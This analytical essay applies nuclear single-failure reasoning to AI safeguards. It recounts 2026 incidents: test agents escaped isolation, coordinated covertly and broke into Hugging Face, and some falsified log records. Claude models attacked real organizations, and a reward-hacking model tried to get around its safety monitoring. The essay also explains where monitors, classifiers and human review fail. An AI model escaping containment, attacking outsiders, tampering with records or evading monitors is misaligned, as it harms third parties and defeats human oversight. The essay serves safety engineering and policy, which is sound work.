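Companies that build large AI models have borrowed the phrase "defense in depth" from the nuclear industry. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both use it to describe their approach to safety, as Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Both companies, like reactor designers, combine several measures because none is good enough alone. Dung and Mai quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs".

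Developers describe six main kinds of safeguard, or measures to prevent harm from an AI model in use. A reviewer deciding whether to give credit for these safeguards would ask what function each one performs, what evidence shows that it works, who tests it, and what it shares with the others.

| Safeguard | Function | Who mostly tests it | What it shares with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teach the model to decline harmful requests and stay within its instructions | The developer, before release | The model itself, which also has to obey any written instructions |
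| Input and output classifiers | Read requests and replies, and block dangerous ones | The developer and government institutes | The developer's servers and settings |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | Spot harmful behavior and raise an alarm | The developer | Records of what the model did, and training that leaves its reasoning readable |
| Containment and permissions | Keep the model away from systems it should not touch | The developer and outside testing firms | Software services and passwords that many tasks use |
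| Account checks | Decide who may use a model with fewer restrictions | The developer | The classifiers, which the developer loosens for approved users |
| Human review | Judge alarms and stop the model | The developer | The monitoring that raises the alarms |

### The evidence for each safeguard

Most evidence for refusal training comes from pre-release tests, which can miss serious faults. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered that some of them had attacked real organizations during tests. It later conceded that its auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Misalignment means that a model acts against its makers' intentions. The company has since added tests for this behavior, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules.

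A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that labels text as permitted or forbidden. It is easier to test than training because testers can run the same requests with and without it. Anthropic credits the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute with rigorous testing of its safeguards.

But a classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document that disclosed it. Nuclear plants start their emergency generators every month partly to catch hidden failures like this. A developer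 could do the same by sending a harmless test request through every route each day and checking that the classifier blocks it.

Monitoring often relies on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task before acting. If developers reward or punish that text during training, the model may learn to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that it did so by accident in a fraction of its training runs. One training mistake could therefore make a model behave worse and make the bad behavior harder to see.

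Account checks can fail together with classifiers. Anthropic gives some outside testers and early partners versions of its models with reduced safeguards against hacking, so they can measure what the models can do or use them for defense. If the company approves the wrong person, it also weakens the classifier that would have blocked that person's requests, so a safety analysis could not count the two as separate layers for that user.

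Human review adds little if reviewers don't trust the alarms. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training exercises, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another. Such a check is most useful if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice answers to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

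| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

A company that accepts an answer whenever two models agree on it would, on the Helm questions, accept a wrong answer in about 60% of the cases where both models were wrong, instead of a third.

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, shared a base architecture, or were more accurate. The researchers' regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would share about 74% of their wrong answers on Helm and about 45% on HuggingFace. A study by Goel and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues cite, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

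Buying from two suppliers does not guarantee two different models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A nuclear reviewer who found two pumps with identical test records would ask whether the same factory had made both.

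When one model grades others, these shared errors distort the grades. Kim and colleagues had the most accurate model from each company grade the rest. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company.

The study is limited as evidence about safeguards because answering multiple-choice questions is far from the job of spotting a dangerous request. The conditional figures also don't show how often both models are wrong, which a joint failure rate would require. And if the answer key is wrong on some questions, models that agree on the right answer count as sharing an error. This would affect the most accurate models most, so it may explain part of their similarity. Still, the pattern matches what Knight and Leveson found with human programmers.

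A test on job applications suggests how similar decisions affect a chain of checks. Researchers simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, the share would have been $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. The 20 screens together rejected about as many applicants as five or six independent screens would have. Some of this similarity is legitimate, since every good screen should reject an unsuitable applicant, and some arose because firms drew the same model.

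### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai looked for shared failures within model training, the first row of the inventory. They asked whether each of seven methods for making models behave as intended would fail under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that only pretends to share its makers' goals.

Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies train models today. In the first, people rate the model's answers and training steers it toward the ones they prefer. In the second, another AI rates the answers by a set of written rules. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The authors judged the first vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and the other two vulnerable to the same five plus collusion between AI systems. Using all three together would therefore add little protection over using one.

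They found a better match in two other methods. One has AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and the other finds and alters the internal patterns that represent concepts such as honesty. They judged that the only clear weakness the two share is that a model may generalize dangerously from its training to new situations. But nobody had shown that debate works in a leading model.

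The paper calls its analysis exploratory and gives no probabilities. Two methods can be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same occasion. The table is also more favorable than the text in places. It lists iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, although the text concedes that it may be prone to both. Like a nuclear reviewer's matrix of shared supports, the table is most useful for identifying where to look for joint failures.

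The paper gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If they failed independently, all ten would fail together once in 10 billion times. With a beta factor of 5%, that would happen about once in 200 times.

Dung and Mai left monitoring and containment out of their analysis but consider them promising additions because they differ so much from training. A company would want to count them as separate layers, and two sets of incidents in 2026 tested whether they were separate.

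### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which work through long tasks on their own using software tools. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved.

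| Layer | State during the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against hacking | Off, so that the test would show the models' full ability | Blocked nothing |
| Standard instructions and automatic review of risky actions | Absent | Blocked nothing |
| Training | Present, though the main model's training had encouraged persistence | Hundreds of agents joined the attack |
| Network isolation | Present | Failed |
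| Security alarms | Present | Raised alarms on June 27, July 5 and July 19 |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Focused on internal coding, not on research tests | Raised no alarm |
| Human response | Present | Let the test continue after the first alarm |

The network boundary depended on a service that supplied the agents with software packages. Many tasks used the same copy of this service and the same password, so agents could use it to pass messages to each other as well as to reach the outside. Two barriers therefore depended on the same service, much as several emergency pumps shared one return line. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, changed it and resumed hacking tests on July 7. By July 8, agents were on the internet again through a different weakness in the same service.

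OpenAI's technical report shows that people noticed warning signs weeks before the intrusion. Around May 26, when agents first reached the internet through the service, an internal team observed both the messages and the forbidden access. On June 27 an alarm led responders to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The first theft of data from Hugging Face came two weeks later, on July 11.

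Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13 and disclosed the attack three days later, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's third alarm came on July 19, and the next day the company connected its agents with the attack and began to contain them. During the July 19 activity, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The monitoring worked that day, but the credentials that could be used to interfere with it were stored with the others.

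The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, even though the agents' written reasoning described it as outside their task and unethical.

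About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, so a flaw in its training was present in almost all of them. They also shared a trigger, the 198 of the test's 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI found that these tasks, 22% of the test, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The 90% figure overstates how readily an average copy would join, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and most never found the board. Among those that did, the training that should have restrained each agent separately failed in almost all of them at once.

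METR's review had a shared dependency too, because the records were too long for people to read and the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They also found falsified entries in about 7% of the records, apparently small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if the monitors read a different record from the one METR received, and a reviewer would want that settled before giving the monitoring any credit. METR's assignment did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

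### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built it. The classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products were off, as at OpenAI.

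That left containment and training, and the open connection weakened both. Anthropic's instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. When Claude reached real companies, it treated them in its written reasoning as part of the exercise. Its training should have stopped it from attacking strangers, but it was acting on a false premise. By the definition in the General Design Criteria, this is a single failure, because the second loss followed from the first. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

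The training did not fail in the same way every time. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, continued in all four of its runs after identifying the target as real in its reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 recognized that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then reasoned its way back to believing the internet was not real. The newest model stopped once it found evidence that its target was real, though Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner. As Anthropic acknowledges, this is weak evidence that newer models are safer, because each model had only one or a few runs and the tasks differed.

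On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident in which the false premise was no longer an excuse. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, again without the safeguards against hacking, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet.

### How long the failures lasted

| Failure | Start | End | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
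| Classifiers not running on contractor conversations | May 2025 | April 2026 | About 11 months | Anthropic began running them |
| Claude models attacking real organizations in tests | April 2026 | July 23, 2026 | About 3 months | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI's agents reaching the internet without permission | May 26 | July 20 | 55 days, with a short interruption | OpenAI's response to its third alarm |
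| Intrusion at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 13 | 2 days | Hugging Face's own defenses |
| Harmful software package that Mythos 5 published | During a test | The same day | About 1 hour | Automatic security at PyPI, a public software registry |

Victims and bystanders sometimes noticed the incidents before the developers did, but not reliably. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic could reach had noticed the attack on its systems. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to the company that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

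OpenAI has since said that its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff should pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The total of about an hour can be compared with the time available, as the NRC does for reactor operators. At Hugging Face, three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first theft of data, so an hour would have been short enough.

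PyPI removed the software package after an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that was scanning packages for malware, and Claude obtained its credentials. An alarm during Claude's long preparations might have given people time to act, but an alarm at publication would have come too late. Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks attempts to leave the test environment before they run, ends the task and then alerts a person. Reactor designers likewise automated protection in the first minutes of an accident.

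### Layers that held, and tests with one added or removed

Some of the surviving layers limited the damage. Hugging Face's permissions stopped one agent from reading a wider set of secrets, and a change that agents proposed to the company's source code never went into use. In February 2026, Anthropic's monitoring showed that a model in training had begun to cheat for higher scores, and the company discarded three days of training to remove the habit. After July, Anthropic searched recent internal tests that had run inside its containment software. It found that models had exploited errors in the settings, but found no case of a model compromising anything outside.

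OpenAI tested what its missing safeguards would have done. The instructions and software that surround its public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test by a factor of more than 100. Automatic review, in which a second model checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record the company tested. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion.

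OpenAI produced these results itself, the first two are preliminary, and it designed the tests knowing what had happened. The tests also measured each safeguard separately, so they don't show how often all of them would fail together. Instructions are the least independent of the three because they work only if the model obeys them, which depends on its training. The review model could have the same blind spots as the model it checks, especially if both come from OpenAI.

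Anthropic ran the opposite experiment by removing a protection. Its staff normally look for training exercises that a model can score well on by cheating, and repair or discard them. For this experiment, the company deliberately trained one model on 80 such exercises, then placed it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated containment and attack simulated outside companies, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

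Real training would contain far fewer bad exercises, so the experiment cannot show how often this would happen. It still matters for combining failure rates, because a badly trained model may work against its monitoring, whereas a broken pump does nothing to defeat the containment building. In that case, a developer that measured its monitor's failure rate on well-behaved models and multiplied it by the rate of training failures would underestimate how often both layers fail.

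## A single-failure test for an AI deployment

After the intrusions of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic worked out which of their safeguards were off, misconfigured or missing. Before release, a reviewer could ask whether a deployment would keep harm within a limit if any one safeguard and everything that depends on it failed. The reviewer could take most of the steps for this test from the nuclear analysis.

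### The procedure

1. Name the harm and set a limit, such as the share of harmful requests that may succeed.
2. Measure how often the model would do the harm with no safeguards. A model that stays within the limit passes without further analysis, much as the NRC's 2026 proposal would give simpler siting rules to reactors with a low unmitigated dose.
3. Choose the events, such as a harmful request from an ordinary customer, an attack by a skilled team, a stolen account, or a model that pursues a harmful aim unprompted. For each event, cross out the safeguards that the event itself defeats.
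4. List the remaining safeguards that have earned credit through tests. Human review belongs on the list only if reviewers can act before the harm happens.
5. Cross out every safeguard that could have stopped working without anyone noticing.
6. Remove one of the remaining safeguards and everything that depends on it, and calculate how much harm gets through. Put it back, remove the next, and keep the worst result.
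7. Compare the worst result with the limit.
8. Look for causes that could defeat several safeguards together, and repeat steps 6 and 7 with joint failure rates.

Let $h_e$ be the share of harmful requests that the model would carry out in event $e$ without safeguards, and $S_e$ the safeguards still on the list after step 5. Let $D(f)$ be the safeguards lost through failure $f$, and $m(A)$ the share of harmful requests that every safeguard in the set $A$ misses. With a limit $L$, the deployment passes if

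$$\max_{e,\,f}\; h_e\, m\big(S_e\setminus D(f)\big)\le L$$

The miss rates should be cautious estimates, because a small test can make a safeguard look better than it is. If a classifier misses 5 of 100 harmful test requests, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence. If it misses 50 of 1,000, the upper bound is about 6%.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a model that works as an agent and tests customers' computers for security flaws. The harm is a break-in at a computer that the customer has no right to touch, and the limit is 1% of harmful requests succeeding. All the numbers in this example are invented. Without safeguards, the model would carry out every such request. The company has three safeguards:

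- Refusal training misses 10% of harmful requests.
- A classifier that reads requests and replies misses 5%.
- Human reviewers, who respond to alarms from a separate monitor, miss 30%.

If the three miss requests independently, the share that gets past all of them is

$$0.10\times0.05\times0.30=0.15\%$$

This is well under the limit, but the test also requires the company to remove each safeguard in turn.

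| Safeguard removed | Harmful requests that succeed | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | Yes |
| Human review | 0.5% | Yes |
| Refusal training | 1.5% | No |
| Classifier | 3% | No |

The deployment fails the test because it depends too heavily on the classifier and the refusals. Three independent safeguards that each missed 10% would barely pass, since any two of them would let through 1%. With all three working, they would let through 0.1%, which is hardly better than the failing design. A company can therefore do better on the test by spreading protection evenly.

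The worst result also depends on what the company assumes about the model and the connections between safeguards:

| Change to the example | Worst result after losing one safeguard |
|---|---|
| No change | 3% |
| Reviewers see only what the classifier flags | 10% |
| Reviewers are too slow to prevent the break-in | 10% |
| Nobody would notice if the classifier stopped running | 30% |
| A thief uses the account of an approved tester, for whom the classifier is off | 30% |
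| The model can complete only a fifth of harmful requests | 0.6% |
| A fourth, independent safeguard misses 30% | 0.9% |

If reviewers see only what the classifier flags, losing the classifier also removes the reviewers, and only the refusals remain. If nobody would notice that the classifier had stopped running, as happened with Anthropic's contractor conversations, the analyst must assume that it has already failed and then remove the refusals, so that only human review remains. Daily test requests would make this fault detectable, and the analyst could then count the classifier as a safeguard again.

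The fourth safeguard could be a permission list that lets the agent connect only to computers the customer has proved it owns. This would bring the worst result to 0.9%, but the deployment would fail again if human reviewers missed 34% of requests instead of 30%.

### When two safeguards miss the same requests

The calculation so far treats the misses as independent. But a request that gets past the model may get past the classifier for the same reason, for instance if the user splits an attack into harmless-looking steps. The classifier may also be a language model, and language models often give the same wrong answers.

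Suppose the company tests 1,000 harmful requests. Refusals miss 100 of them, and the classifier misses 40 of those 100 plus 10 of the other 900. The classifier still misses 5% in all, so testing each safeguard separately gives the same results as before. But 40 requests now get past both refusals and the classifier, instead of the five expected if the safeguards failed independently, and human reviewers miss 12 of those 40. So 1.2% of harmful requests succeed with all three safeguards working, which already exceeds the deployment's limit. Without human review, the figure rises to 4%.

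The company can find the overlap by running both safeguards on the same requests and recording which requests each one misses. A difference between 40 and five would be easy to see, even in a test of this size.

Adding a fourth safeguard would not solve the problem, because the test would remove that safeguard in turn and the original three would still let through 1.2%. The company has to improve the refusals or the human review, or reduce the overlap until the classifier misses no more than a third of what the refusals miss.

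### Repeated attempts

A limit on single requests says little about a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (all three safeguards, independent misses) | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |
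| 1% (the limit) | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 3% (without the classifier) | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

An attacker facing the complete set of safeguards has a more than 1% chance of getting through at least once in seven attempts. To hold that chance to 1% over 100 attempts, the company would need safeguards that miss only about one attempt in 10,000.

The formula treats attempts as independent, which is only an approximation. Someone who repeats a blocked request word for word may never succeed, while an attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts. The company can also limit the number of attempts. If it closes an account after three blocked requests, 100 attempts require at least 34 accounts. This helps only if accounts are hard to get, so the analyst should test how easily someone can open new ones before giving credit for the limit.

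The limit for a severe harm should therefore cover a whole campaign, meaning everything one determined attacker could try. A limit per campaign still doesn't account for the number of attackers. If customers made 10,000 harmful requests a month, 15 would succeed with all three safeguards working independently, and 300 without the classifier.

### When human review counts

An answer that reveals a dangerous recipe does its harm within seconds, so the company can't credit a next-day review as protection against that event. An agent's task may take hours, which gives reviewers a chance to intervene. The company can apply the NRC's time test for reactor operators to those reviewers.

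Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports recent response times. In September 2026 a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, which would have left reviewers ample time.

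Suppose the agent in the invented example could break into a computer 20 minutes after its first suspicious action. At the September speeds, a reviewer would open the alert after 18 minutes and have two minutes to understand it and stop the agent. That leaves no margin, so human review gets no credit. The company could instead pause the agent as soon as the alarm sounds and let a person decide later whether to resume. The automatic pause would then get the credit, and the company would have to show that it works without the reviewer.

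### What the rule would demand

The test requires a second adequate safeguard of a different kind. If one safeguard is lost, whatever remains must keep harm within the limit, so a weak backup is not enough. Two classifiers built on the same model would probably count as one safeguard. A permission list differs in kind from a classifier because it blocks unlisted connections however innocent the request looks.

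**Tests with safeguards disabled.** To find out what happens without the classifier, a developer has to test without it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already provides for such tests. Under this voluntary code, which developers can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, evaluation teams should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked real organizations during tests that ran with safeguards off, so the test environment needs containment that still works after one failure. Some of this work doesn't require disabling safeguards. The developer can let each safeguard label every test request without blocking it, then calculate from the records what would have happened without each one.

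**Limits on changes during outages.** In the example, 20 times as many harmful requests succeed without the classifier as with it, so a 36-hour outage lets through as many as a normal month. The company would limit how long the classifier could be down before it shut down the service, a rule modeled on reactor operating limits. Until the classifier was working again, the company would not launch a new model, loosen restrictions on any account or do maintenance on the monitor.

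**Automatic stops.** A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, but a chatbot that stops answering does nothing further, so a developer can set the service to reject all requests whenever the classifier fails to respond. OpenAI has built a system called Control Room that halts the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the shared software that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own switch. OpenAI has also recommended monitoring that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the affected training run, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

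Stopping can itself cause harm. An agent halted halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them unusable, and someone who learned how to trigger the stop could use it to disrupt the service. The developer would have to design safe stopping points for long tasks, and a customer that cannot tolerate an interruption would need another way to do the work. Automatic stops also deal only with failures the system can detect. If the classifier is running normally but fails to recognize a new kind of attack, nothing triggers the stop, and the other safeguards have to keep the harm within the limit.

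### Released and stolen weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer's classifier, account checks, monitoring and reviewers cover only use on the developer's own servers, and a user who runs the model elsewhere can leave them out. Refusal training is built into the weights, but a user can undo much of it by fine-tuning, or training the model further on new examples. The EU code lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of risk that developers should consider.

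When the single-failure test is applied to a model with open weights, the event is the download, which defeats every safeguard on the servers at once. Only refusal training is left, and the analyst then removes that as the single failure. The result is the model's rate without safeguards, so the model passes only if that rate is within the limit. The agent in the example would fail with a rate of 100%, and the weaker version, which can complete a fifth of harmful requests, would also fail.

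A developer could try to lower the unprotected rate by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This safeguard is harder to remove than a refusal because there is no hidden ability to uncover, but a user with the missing material could still teach it to the model. Evidence that the safeguard works would have to come from testers who try to do this with as much money and skill as the attackers in the chosen event.

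If a safeguard fails or a new attack appears, the developer also cannot pause a copy on someone else's computer, repair its classifier or recall it. A staged release keeps these options open for longer. The EU code gives the example of vetting users and not offering the weights for download at first.

Supporters of open release can object that the test ignores what is already available. Withholding a new model may prevent little harm if a rival's equally capable model can already be downloaded. The EU code accepts a similar argument about theft, since developers need not apply its security commitment to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. A regulator could limit the added harm instead of the total, but it would then need a reliable way to compare the two models, and each release would raise the baseline for the next one.

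American law can also apply to released weights. The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as SB 315. Its engrossed text, a version from before final passage, defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers downloads as well as online services.

A closed model is in the same position if its weights are stolen. The safeguards on the developer's servers no longer apply to the stolen copy, so the protection of the weights is itself a safety system. If one stolen password were enough to copy the weights, the deployment would fail the single-failure test however good its classifier was. The developer would need at least two independent barriers, such as encryption with keys stored in separate hardware and a limit on how much data can leave the network.

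### Objections and replies

An attacker looks for the weakest combination of conditions, such as a moment when one of two pumps is already out of service, whereas a random failure coincides with such a moment only by chance. Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa (2024) discuss this problem for cyberattacks on nuclear plants in *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin*. They argue that a plant's claim to be safe should rest on how difficult an attack would be, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack well enough to make a credible claim from it. They also quote an NRC policy that left sabotage out of the agency's safety goals because there was "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk".

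The single-failure test partly meets this objection because the analyst removes a safeguard without asking how likely its loss is, so the removal can represent an attacker who has found a way past it. But the miss rates of the remaining safeguards come from a fixed set of test requests, and a real attacker would choose harder ones. A better limit would be based on how much effort a skilled team needs to succeed. If testers spend 1,000 hours attacking the deployment with one safeguard off and never succeed, the true rate is below one success in about 330 hours at 95% confidence, provided that real attackers are no better than the testers. Youngblood and colleagues concede that they have no working measure of difficulty for cyberattacks, and AI developers would have the same problem.

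Like the nuclear criterion, the test sets a minimum. It does not cover an attacker who defeats two safeguards one after the other, unless a single trick defeats both. A regulator worried about attacks by governments or well-funded criminals might remove two safeguards at a time. In the invented example, between 5% and 30% of harmful requests would then succeed.

A classifier's miss rate drifts as attackers publish tricks that work, developers update models, and customers find new uses. A classifier that missed 5% of harmful requests in March may miss 10% by June. Reactor owners test their equipment regularly because it wears out, and an AI developer could test a classifier regularly too. The developer could run the same 1,000 harmful requests each week to detect changes in the system, and add new attacks as they appear to detect changes in what attackers do. A rise from 50 misses to 100 on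 the original requests would stand out.

Under the EU code, a developer must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to believe that its safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. A yearly check alone would be too slow for the margins in the example, so a single-failure rule would have to specify how long a test result stays valid.

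**Safeguards also burden legitimate users.** If a service handles a million legitimate requests a day and a classifier wrongly blocks 0.2% of them, customers face 2,000 frustrating refusals a day. A second filter that makes different mistakes could nearly double that number. Human review is also expensive. If the monitor raises 1,000 alarms a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers would also read customers' private work.

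The best reply is to use the test sparingly. This fits reactor experience, where a spare mattered far more in some systems than in others. A regulator could apply the test only to severe harms, and step 2 already exempts models that could not cause them. Failures also disrupt work. After the September breach, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

A developer could define its safeguards to suit itself, for example by splitting one classifier into a filter for requests and a filter for replies and counting them as two. The reviewer would have to judge whether one trick, one wrong setting or one faulty update could defeat both. Engineers argued at length over how to classify NuScale's valve, and AI developers would have even less operating history to settle such a dispute.

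### What existing rules require

The EU code comes fairly close to requiring the test. Measure 4.1 calls for a safety margin when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. According to the European Commission's text, this margin must allow for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be robust against attack, given how the developer releases the model. The developer must also report how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk from the model at its full ability, and name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail.

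A developer could satisfy all of this with a single-failure analysis, but none of the measures on accepting or reducing risk requires one. The developer may decide how large the margin is and whether it covers the complete loss of a classifier. The EU's AI Office, which receives the reports, could ask for the analysis without a change to the code, because the loss of a safeguard is an obvious condition under which a justification might fail.

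Illinois's engrossed bill leaves more to the developer. Its main duties apply to companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also describe how they review whether their safeguards are adequate before they deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.

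The law requires an independent audit every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. The auditor checks compliance with the act's framework requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also explains. Those requirements don't oblige a company to include a single-failure test in its framework, but if it did include one, the auditor could check whether the company had carried it out.

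Developers' frameworks generally judge safeguards as a set. By 2025, twelve companies had published such frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a system with "High" capability. The company in the invented example could argue that 0.15% meets this standard, although its deployment fails the single-failure test. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since the summer of 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

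OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) comes closer to a single-failure criterion than any other developer's statement. It describes layers of protection that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard", so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continuously attack its containment. The layers share the aim of the single-failure criterion, but OpenAI's standard for moving from one stage to the next is that the combined protections are sufficient. It relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's behavior, and more on that behavior and on system controls after release. A removal test at each stage would show whether the layers it relies on less at that stage could hold without the others.

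The test could also be part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover only training, not released products. A developer could add a table of removed safeguards to its safety documentation even before it knows how to make the whole argument rigorous.

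Nobody appears to have proposed a single-failure rule for AI deployments. The closest published discussion may be *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), which applies lessons from other safety-critical fields to AI and cites their defense-in-depth requirements, including the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. Aircraft designers have long worked under that rule, and they too must show that the parts they treat as independent don't share a cause of failure.
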